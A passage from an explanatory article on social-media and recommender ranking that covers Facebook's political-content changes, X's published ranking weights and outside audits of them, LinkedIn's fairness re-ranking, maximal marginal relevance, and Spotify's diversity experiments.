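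*Science*, which had published the original study, printed the criticism in September 2024 with a response from the original researchers and an editorial. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly acknowledged changing its algorithm but that the researchers had not widely discussed the change. Wagner had earlier written that Meta set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, but he had also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranker might have given different results.

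The dispute mainly affects the finding on untrustworthy content. Related experiments support the finding that people's attitudes changed little. When the same project removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds, they saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their polarization did not measurably change. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports another experiment that cut exposure to such sources by about 70% and also had no measurable effect on the outcomes the researchers chose in advance.

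None of these experiments could detect what the Polish party described, because publishers and parties were still writing for users whose feeds hadn't changed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same objection to the chronological feed study. The experiments are fairly good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months has little effect on that person's politics, but they don't show what happens when a formula changes for everyone and publishers adapt to it for years.

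### Political content since 2021

Facebook eventually reduced the weights it had raised, at least for politics. In August 2021, it announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal statement that Facebook removed all the weight on those two predictions for civic posts that year. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive topics such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Backstrom added that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook had a team to limit the damage.

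Meta said in an April 2023 update to *Political Content in Feeds* (2021) that it was continuing to move away from ranking political content by engagement and was giving more weight to predictions based on user surveys. In early 2024 it stopped proactively recommending political posts from accounts that people didn't follow. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) concludes that Facebook's changes in this period made news in general less visible.

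Meta partly reversed course in January 2025. Xinhua's *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads* (2025) reported that the company would recommend more political content, based on signals about each person's interests, and give people more control over how much they saw. According to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, the company now treats political posts more like other posts and may again recommend them from accounts that people don't follow.

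Facebook still orders posts by a single score, which it now calculates for about 500 posts per person, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that in October 2026 Facebook began letting people add or remove interests by typing requests to a chatbot.

The 2018 point values are public only because of a leak. Unlike X, which has published some of its weights, Meta has not released its current weights, so outsiders can't tell whether predicted comments again affect how it ranks political posts.

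## X: published weights and outside audits

Twitter, now X, published much of the code for its "For You" feed on March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. A file released with the code gave the ranking weights, including how many points a reply earned. Researchers had meanwhile been recording the posts that the ranker showed to real people, so it is possible to compare what Twitter chose to reward with which posts benefited.

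### The 2023 formula

Twitter's model predicted ten things a person might do with a post. The ranker multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results, as Pinterest's does. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces the weights. The table applies six of them to one post and one viewer, with invented probabilities:

| Predicted action | Weight | Probability | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
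| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 2% | 0.270 |
| Reply that the author then responds to | 75 | 0.5% | 0.375 |
| Negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| Total | | | 0.594 |

The other four weights were 12 for opening the author's profile and then liking or replying, 11 for opening the conversation and then liking or replying, 10 for staying in the conversation for two minutes, and 0.005 for watching half of a video. The example sets the probabilities of these four actions to zero.

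This viewer is five times as likely to like the post as to reply to it, yet replies supply more than 90% of the positive points. A post that the viewer was certain to like but would do nothing else with would score 0.5 and rank lower. If the chance of a report rose from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 600, it would cancel the whole score.

The newer weights that X published in 2026 apply to predictions about one viewer. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the newer code, explains that the formula doesn't count the likes or reports a post has already received. Many people had divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are also far rarer than likes, so their weight has to be large to have any effect.

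The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* describes the high weight on negative feedback as good news for users, because spending a few minutes marking unwanted posts can improve a feed. It also notes that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics, quotes an early reading in which a reply is worth 27 reposts. In the table above, a reply is worth 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes. Whoever made the early reading may have seen an earlier version of the file or confused reposts with likes.

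### What the later releases disclose

CSMaP pointed out that Twitter's 2023 release left out the data, the trained model that made the predictions, and many of the system's settings. Outsiders could see that Twitter multiplied the predicted chance of a reply by 13.5, but they couldn't find out why the model gave a particular post a 2% chance of getting one.

X published new code in January 2026, and Musk promised to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought the code would be of little use to anyone trying to understand how X works. In August, X released much more, including the ranking weights and the filters, and said that people outside the company could run some of the systems themselves, according to a TechCrunch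 report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. People who had posted at least ten times in a month could also download a file showing whether X had labeled their account or posts.

The model now makes about 60 predictions for each post, and some of the weights have changed considerably:

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
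| Reply | 13.5 | 5, or 20 for an original post when the two people follow each other |
| Copying the link | Not in the formula | 20 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The 2026 figures come from JOPR, who read the code with the help of an AI tool. Social Media Today, citing Business Insider's separate reading, also reports about 20 points for copying a link and about 5 for a reply.

X makes several adjustments after computing the weighted sum. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a person doesn't follow by 0.75. An author's second post in the list keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, but never below 25%. X can also move a little-seen post by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around 15th place. Someone who knew only the weights would therefore often get the order wrong.

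Publishing the code lets outsiders check some of the company's statements about its ranking, and it shows creators which actions X values. It can't prove that X runs the same code on its servers. The published code also goes out of date quickly. The Tom's Guide article *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported in October 2026 that Musk had announced two more changes.

X releases its code by choice, but the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law, makes some disclosure compulsory. Online platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria, why some matter more than others, and any options people have to change the parameters. The law doesn't require platforms to publish code or numerical weights, so X's August release goes further in that respect.

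Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. Profiling means automatically analysing personal data to predict things like someone's interests or behaviour. One way to comply is to offer a feed of the newest posts from followed accounts. These platforms must also give approved researchers access to data for studying risks to society. The data may be more useful to researchers than the code, because they can't tell from the code what people saw.

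### What the ranker promoted in 2023

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compares Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for the same people at the same moment. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through an online panel. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about these posts, which were shown in random order without advertisements.

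Participants answered questions about the emotions in each post, the emotions it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. For political posts, they also rated how far left or right the post was, and said whether it expressed hostility to the other side and how it made them feel about each side. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

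The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary from post to post. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average post in the ranked feed above about 68% of posts in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
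| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The last two rows compare what people say they want (stated preferences) with what their behaviour suggests they want (revealed preferences). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet the audit's participants wanted the ranked feed's posts only slightly more than the chronological feed's, and wanted its political posts less.

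Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that Twitter tests its rankers for retention and that pleasant feelings bring people back. It made them somewhat happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The pattern was similar when the researchers had GPT-4 rate the posts instead, so the results don't depend only on how participants interpreted the posts.

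The sample was younger than Twitter's users as a whole, and 56% identified as Democrats, compared with 43% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Like Facebook's A/B tests, the audit did not measure any effect the ranker had on what users post.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues used the same data to see which accounts gained from ranking. They matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Musk's posts appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility, but this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and its verification status. The analysis is observational, so it can't show that Musk's attention caused the gains. But the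 published weights don't show whose posts would spread, so outsiders could learn that only from people's actual feeds.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then tested a hypothetical alternative feed. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 posts 1 if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random.

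Posts in this feed were happier than those in Twitter's feed and showed less anger, partisanship and hostility between political sides. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of political posts attacking the other side stayed about the same. The fall in partisanship came mostly from showing fewer posts by political opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides were no better than with Twitter's feed.

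Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. The evidence for this is limited, because the new feed could draw on only about 20 posts per person, and Twitter's ranker had picked about half of them. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if the feed had more of them to choose from.

### Values and replies

Researchers can also find out what people want by asking about their values rather than about particular posts. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated 19 values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, from a standard psychological scale. A language model trained on human judgements then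 scored how strongly each post in their feeds expressed the same values.

The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that each person followed. They estimated how the values in a post were related to its chances of reaching the "For You" feed. At the level of four broad groups, the results were:

| Group of values | Association with promotion |
|---|---|
| Conservation, such as tradition, security and obeying rules | +0.133 |
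| Openness to change | +0.034 |
| Self-enhancement, such as achievement and power | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence, such as caring and concern for nature | −0.054 |

To compare these patterns with what participants cared about, the researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts by accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values the ranker promoted. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, and the ranker then tended to favour the posts that fitted those values less well. The correlation with the values the ranker promoted is weak, though, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

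Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in people's own engagement, because the ranker learns from it:

| Correlation with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranker promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often replied to argue. The 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like, though replies made up only 6.8% of interactions. Suppose that out of 1,000 interactions, 68 are replies and the rest are likes. If the ranker's predictions match those rates, replies contribute 918 points (68 × 13.5) and likes 466 (932 × 0.5). About two-thirds of the points then come from the kind of engagement that is the weakest evidence of what people value. Someone who argues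 with a post could then see more posts like it and keep arguing.

The researchers therefore attribute the tension to engagement itself. They argue that even a ranker that predicted people's behaviour perfectly could promote posts at odds with their values, because people react to such posts. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the study's results when it reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study found that pattern only in Democrats' replies.

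The evidence on replies is also thin. It comes from 961 interactions by 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, there were only about 65. Epstein and colleagues write that the explanation still needs an experimental test.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave the study some support in an August 2026 response, which 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. X had therefore given that prediction "a 15x boost" for friends' posts a month earlier, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

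Raising the weight on replies to friends' posts can reduce angry replies to strangers, because posts compete for the same places. Suppose a person has a 4% chance of replying to a stranger's provocative post and a 2% chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo. If both replies have a weight of 5, they add 0.20 to the stranger's post's score and 0.10 to the photo's. If the weight for the friend rises to 20, the photo gets 0.40 instead.

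Outsiders can check part of Bier's statement against the published code. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the new weight four times the old one rather than 15 times. Outsiders can't use the code to confirm how much ragebait fell, because that would take data on what people saw before and after the change, which X has not published.

### Experiments on hostile posts and chronological feeds

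The two audits show what the ranker promoted, but not whether it changed users' attitudes beyond the moment of reading. In a field experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi, who also worked on the value study, and colleagues tested this on X during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, 1,256 volunteers used a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they browsed, without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to political opponents or support for undemocratic actions, and the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others.

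People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of the long-run rise in Americans' dislike of the other party. Two points is a small change for one person, but the experiment lasted only ten days, and it doesn't show whether the effect would grow or fade. Milli and colleagues note that moving hostile posts down didn't reduce how much people liked and shared.

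The result seems to conflict with the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which three months of a chronological feed had no measurable effect on polarization. But that experiment replaced the whole ranker, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts. A chronological feed may remove some hostile posts and bring in others.

Twitter's long-run evidence gives this some support. For years the company kept a random holdout group of users on a chronological feed. These users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the ranked feed. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich found that marginally abusive posts made up a slightly larger share of the chronological feed than of the ranked one. The holdout group still saw fewer abusive posts in total because they saw fewer posts overall. One likely reason for the larger share is that a chronological feed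 doesn't penalize posts that people would report or mark as unwanted.

This seems to contradict the audit by Milli and colleagues, in which the chronological feed was less hostile. Timing may explain part of the difference, since the audit took place after Musk bought the company. The two findings also concern different kinds of posts. An attack on the other party can draw many replies and few reports, so the ranker may promote it while demoting insults that people report. A chronological feed may therefore contain a smaller share of attacks on the other party and a slightly larger share of insults.

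The 38% figure also shows how far behaviour and opinion can diverge. It means that people with the ranked feed looked at about 61% more posts (1 ÷ 0.62), yet participants in the audit wanted the ranked feed's posts only 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological ones. These figures come from different years and use different units, but a team that looked only at the number of posts viewed would think people strongly preferred the ranked feed.

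Turning a ranker off may not undo its earlier effects. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment in 2023 with nearly 5,000 American users. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and moved towards more conservative positions on some political questions. Switching from ranked to chronological had no comparable effect. This may be because people follow accounts they discover through the ranker, then keep seeing posts from those accounts in their chronological feed. If so, taking the ranker away from existing users, as the Facebook experiment did, can miss effects it has already had.

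### What behaviour and surveys each miss

Revealed preferences have practical advantages because every visit produces data, and the data doesn't depend on people's own reports, which can overstate how many serious posts they read. But a ranker that learns from replies can't easily distinguish arguments from other conversations, and behaviour shows only what people chose from the posts available to them.

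People's *ideal* preferences, meaning what they would like to want, differ from their actual ones even in calm conditions. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports experiments that compared recommendations based on each. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on their actual preferences, and they enjoyed them more. But people who got recommendations based on their ideal preferences felt that their time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A platform that judged the two systems by clicks alone would therefore choose the one based on actual preferences, even though people were less willing to use it again.

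Stated preferences also have limits. A platform has to predict most survey answers, as YouTube does, partly from behaviour. People may also give the answer that makes them look good. Platforms can ask about values instead of individual posts, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) shows that people can use such answers to control a feed. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, people set weights on the values they wanted to see, and the resulting feeds matched those values and differed greatly from the usual ones. The experiments show that the controls work, but not that people are better off after a month of using them. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds which show people only their own values would be "very scary".

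Both kinds of preference reflect only the viewer's interests. A person may enjoy an attack on the other party, share it, and sincerely say in a survey that they want more like it. Clicks and surveys would then agree, and the people under attack would have no say. To protect them, a platform has to add a separate objective, as Piccardi and colleagues did when they moved hostile posts down regardless of who wanted them.

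Milli and colleagues tested a variant of their survey-based feed that broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side instead of at random. Ties were common because readers rated about 20 posts with only three possible answers. The variant greatly reduced hostile posts compared with both original feeds, without increasing the number of posts from the reader's own side. Since it only chose among posts that a reader had rated equally, it satisfied their stated preferences exactly as well as the random version.

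## LinkedIn and Spotify: fairness and diversity in the ranked list

X lowers the score of an author's second post, so that post's score depends partly on what is already above it. Diversity needs a rule of this kind because a post is repetitive only in relation to other posts. Fairness between groups often needs one too. If a recruiter searches for accountants and the first 25 results are all men, the problem is visible only in the page as a whole. The order of the results matters as well as which candidates are included. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that recruiters give the top of a list far more attention than the rest, so a candidate in 90th place gains little from being on it.

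### Minimum and maximum counts

LinkedIn sells a search tool called Recruiter to people who are hiring. A model scores the candidates for each search by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. In 2018, LinkedIn tested an extra step that re-ranks the candidates so that each gender appears in proportion. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) explains how this step works.

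The step needs a target share, p, for each group. LinkedIn takes it from everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria. If 30% of the people who match a search are women, the target for women is 0.3. For every k, the first k places must then satisfy

⌊p × k⌋ ≤ number of people from the group ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

The brackets on the left mean rounding down, and the brackets on the right mean rounding up. If the target share of women is 0.3, the first four places must include at least one woman (1.2 rounded down) and at most two (1.2 rounded up). Because the limits apply at every position, a list can't meet them by putting all the women at the bottom.

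The DetGreedy algorithm fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the algorithm takes that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group still below its maximum.

A real list of ten shows the effect. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, collected it from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. TaskRabbit's scores put seven men above three women, so the women's share is 30%:

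| Place | Minimum number of women so far | Order by score | Order after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 0.777 | Man, 0.777 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 0.776 | Man, 0.776 |
| 3 | 0 | Man, 0.724 | Man, 0.724 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 0.724 | Woman, 0.689 |
| 5 | 1 | Man, 0.719 | Man, 0.724 |
| 6 | 1 | Man, 0.695 | Man, 0.719 |
| 7 | 2 | Man, 0.691 | Woman, 0.680 |
| 8 | 2 | Woman, 0.689 | Man, 0.695 |
| 9 | 2 | Woman, 0.680 | Man, 0.691 |
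| 10 | 3 | Woman, 0.679 | Woman, 0.679 |

Men keep the first three places because their scores are higher and the minimum number of women is still zero. At the fourth place, the minimum rises to one, so the highest-scoring woman moves up from eighth. The men she passes drop by one or two places. Within each gender, the order by score stays the same.

DetGreedy can miss a group's minimum when there are four or more groups. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two best candidates come from the two small groups. They take the first two places, and both large groups are then due a candidate at the third place, which only one can fill. Geyik and colleagues prove that this can't happen with three groups or fewer, and they offer another algorithm, DetConstSort, that always meets the minimums. LinkedIn chose DetGreedy because it was simple and, in simulations, lost the least relevance.

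Recruiter scores candidates in two stages, and LinkedIn re-ranks after each one. A single correction at the end could not restore any women the first stage had already dropped.

### The live test

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave the re-ranked results to a random half of the Recruiter users in a test that covered hundreds of thousands of them. The share of searches with representative results, meaning that no gender fell below its minimum at any position, rose from 33% to 95%. The team also measured skew:

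skew = ln(group's share of the first k places ÷ target share)

For the worse-off gender in the first 100 places, average skew rose from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% of the target share to about 99%. The number of messages that recruiters sent to candidates and the number that candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then released the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

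The test is good evidence that LinkedIn could make its lists representative without recruiters sending noticeably fewer messages, but much weaker evidence that women benefited. The re-ranking step imposes representation, so the rise to 95% mainly confirms that the software worked. The message counts are totals for all candidates, so they would look the same if recruiters had skipped the women who moved up and written to the same men as before. Sühr and colleagues criticize the evaluation for covering business metrics but not whether outcomes became more equal.

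### Who sets the targets

The result depends heavily on the target. Sühr and colleagues used 42%, the share of women among all TaskRabbit workers, instead of the 30% in this list. With that target, the same three women would come third, fifth and eighth, and the rule would require a fourth woman in tenth place, but the list has only three.

LinkedIn's approach roughly follows equality of opportunity, under which qualified people should have the same chance of appearing whatever their group. A target based on all candidates, qualified or not, would follow demographic parity instead. Geyik and colleagues treat the choice between the two as an ethical, social and legal one that can't be settled by an algorithm, and report that product, legal and public relations staff all had to agree on it.

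A target based on the pool of qualified candidates depends on the recruiter's definition of qualified. If the recruiter requires ten years of unbroken employment and few women meet that condition, the target share of women falls, and a list with few women counts as representative.

LinkedIn has since refined its position. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Jain, Wu and colleagues (2023) note that definitions of fairness can be incompatible, and they separate the equal treatment they expect of an AI model from the company's wider efforts to make its products equitable. People outside such companies also disagree about what is fair. In interviews for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), most participants focused on fairness to job seekers, but some also wanted fairness between hiring companies.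 Gender targets do not help a small company that gets fewer suitable candidates than a large one.

### Unknown group labels

A ranker needs gender data to balance women and men in its results. LinkedIn's system used inferred gender, which can be wrong. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) combined DetConstSort with five algorithms that infer people's demographic groups. Errors in the inferences could void the guarantee of fair representation, often at the expense of vulnerable groups. In some cases, re-ranking for fairness disadvantaged a group that ordinary ranking had not, such as Hispanic men in one dataset.

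Fairness by race is harder still to measure, because only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race to the company. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn now measures it with probabilities instead of assigning each member a race. The system estimates these probabilities from census data on surnames and places. Someone with a 70% chance of being Hispanic then has a weight of 0.7 in the average for Hispanic members. Encryption keeps the team that holds the probabilities from seeing individuals' ranking results, and the system deletes the individual data afterwards.

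LinkedIn has used this method on two ranking systems and found no statistically significant disparities in either. In one test, it compared members in neighbouring places in a ranking to check whether the system had put people from historically marginalized groups below less relevant candidates. In the other, it compared the quality of recommendations that members of six racial and ethnic groups received. The results don't prove equal treatment, since uncertain labels can distort a comparison between groups, and LinkedIn excluded residents of some states because of privacy laws.

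Probabilities are enough to compare group averages, but DetGreedy has to assign each candidate to one group before it can count them. LinkedIn's privacy rules forbid assigning candidates to a single racial group, so the company can use probabilities to look for a racial disparity but couldn't use DetGreedy's minimum counts to correct one.

### Whether a higher place leads to a job

Sühr and colleagues tested the step that LinkedIn's experiment left out. They recruited 1,079 people online to act as employers, showed them lists of ten TaskRabbit workers, and asked them to choose four in order of preference. Each list had three women. Some participants saw TaskRabbit's order, some saw a random order, and some saw a list re-ranked by DetGreedy with the 42% target.

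| Job | Women among first choices, TaskRabbit's order | Women among first choices, DetGreedy | Women among all four choices, TaskRabbit's order | Women among all four choices, DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking had more effect on how often participants chose a woman first than on how many women they chose overall, partly because women already made up close to 30% of overall choices for two of the jobs. Much of the gain came from breaking up the original order. For moving assistance, a random order raised women's share of first choices to 22.0%.

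The gain also depended on how the women's profiles compared with the men's. In the list from the worked example, the profiles were similar, and re-ranking raised the women's share of all choices for moving jobs from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another list, the women had completed far fewer tasks, and their share rose only from 16.5% to 18.4%. A higher position did little to offset a weaker record. Women's records on such sites may be weaker partly because earlier rankings brought them less work.

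These participants had little at stake, since no one was really hiring. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, over 27 months and 58,765 vacancies. Recruiters could look at candidates recommended by an AI system before searching a database themselves. The AI's lists alone were less fair to women than those from recruiters working alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates.

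That is encouraging for human oversight, but the recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the recommendations, often based on how hard the job seemed to fill. The two groups of vacancies may therefore have differed in other ways. Jobindex also doesn't know which candidates got the jobs.

### Maximal marginal relevance

Minimum counts need named groups. A podcast app may simply want to avoid recommending five versions of the same thing, and the standard rule for this uses similarity instead. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it for search results and for choosing passages to include in a summary. The rule, maximal marginal relevance, builds a list one item at a time. In the notation of Carraro and Bridge (2024), in *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large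 Language Models*, each step adds the item i with the highest value of

λ × relevance(i) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity between i and any item already in the list)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts. Take three invented podcasts:

| Podcast | Relevance | Similarity to A |
|---|---|---|
| A, true crime | 0.9 | – |
| B, also true crime | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C, cooking | 0.6 | 0.1 |

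A comes first because it is the most relevant and the list is still empty. If λ is 0.7, B scores 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.29 and C scores 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39, so C comes second. B would come second only if λ were above 0.8. A formula that scored each podcast separately would always put B second.

The rule never revises an earlier choice, so it can miss the best combination. But there are more than 10²⁶ ways to choose 10 items from the 2,000 that Pinterest retrieves, and no ranker can compare them all while a page loads. The penalty also only lowers an item's score, so a near-copy will still get in if its lead in relevance is large enough. The result is also only as good as the similarity measure. Carraro and Bridge note that some researchers think the usual diversity metrics poorly match people's own sense of variety.

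### Spotify's podcast experiment

A Spotify experiment from April 2019 shows what can happen to variety when a recommender has no such rule. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analysed two weeks of data on 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. They all saw a row of ten suggestions called "Podcasts to Try". For one group, Spotify filled the row with the podcasts most popular among people of the same age group, gender and country. For the other, a neural network chose podcasts based mainly on each person's music listening.

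Personalization raised podcast streams per user by 28.9%. Nearly all of the increase came from more people trying a podcast, since those who would have listened anyway didn't listen more.

The researchers then looked at the categories people listened to, such as comedy or true crime. They measured diversity within each user by entropy:

entropy = −Σ s × ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's streams in each category. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, and someone who divides their streams equally between two scores about 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalization.

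Diversity across users, by contrast, rose by 6.0%. The researchers measured it by comparing each listener's mix of categories with the average mix, so a score of 0 would mean everyone had the same mix.

Both results can hold because they answer different questions. Suppose four people each listen equally to categories A and B, because the popular list contains both. Personalization then gives each of them a single favourite:

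| | What the four people hear | Entropy of each person | Diversity across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular list | AB, AB, AB, AB | 0.69 | 0 |
| Personalized lists | A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.25 |

With the recommender, each person hears less variety, but listeners as a group hear more. A company that reported only the group figure could truthfully say its recommender had increased diversity. Holtz and colleagues found that listening also became less concentrated on the most popular podcasts, which is good for small producers but doesn't give any one listener more variety.

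The fall in diversity within users is less certain than the rise in listening. The comparison leaves out people who streamed nothing, and personalization led 36% more people to try a podcast, which changed who was included. If people who streamed nothing are counted as having zero entropy, average entropy *rose* by 21%, simply because fewer people were at zero. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect on people who would have listened under either system, and again found a decrease. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age explain the relevant differences between these people and the rest. The figure for diversity across users also covers only people who listened.

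The effects shrank quickly once the test ended. This is weak evidence about the effects of years of personalization, because Spotify briefly removed the row and then gave everyone the personalized version. The experiment also doesn't measure the downsides of adding variety, because neither group's recommendations had diversity as a goal. Spotify might have a commercial reason to add variety, since other research on its users found that people with more varied listening are less likely to leave, though this is only an association.

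### Live tests in 2025 and 2026

Spotify later made the balance between music and podcasts an explicit part of its home page. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores a whole page by its relevance minus a penalty for departing from a target mix. An earlier version took the target from the person's last 90 days of listening. Since March 2025, a model has chosen the target to suit the moment, using information such as the time of day and the device. In a live test against the earlier version, people streamed podcasts 36.6% more often when Spotify showed them, and total listening time rose by 1.28%. But the model learns from whether people stream anything from the page, so it will offer variety only as long as that leads people to stream.

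Spotify has also added variety before ranking. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports a 21-day test in which Spotify added a new source of candidates and left the ranker unchanged. Streams outside people's usual listening rose by 5.4%, and such streams from shows new to the listener rose by 14.3%, with no harm to the guardrail metrics.

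Two Chinese companies also report gains without a loss of engagement. At the video app Kuaishou, *ConAlign* (2026) increased diversity and raised daily users by 0.069%, while short-term engagement stayed level or improved. At the online retailer JD, *DEGR* (2026) raised a click rate on the home page by 1.22% with a constraint that kept exploration diverse, and by 0.72% without it.

A recommender of cultural activities had a very different result. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) describes a ten-day test with about 400,000 users. Re-ranking for diversity improved the company's diversity metric by 12% but reduced click-through by about 37%. A version that ignored each activity's relevance to the user improved the metric by 15% and reduced clicks by about 46%.

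The results may differ because the variety came from different sources. Kuaishou's method is designed to recover interests that biased training data had hidden, so the extra variety consisted partly of videos people already wanted. The cultural recommender started with a list sorted by relevance and gave up some of that relevance for variety. Companies are also more likely to publish systems they kept, so the published successes probably understate the usual downside of adding diversity.

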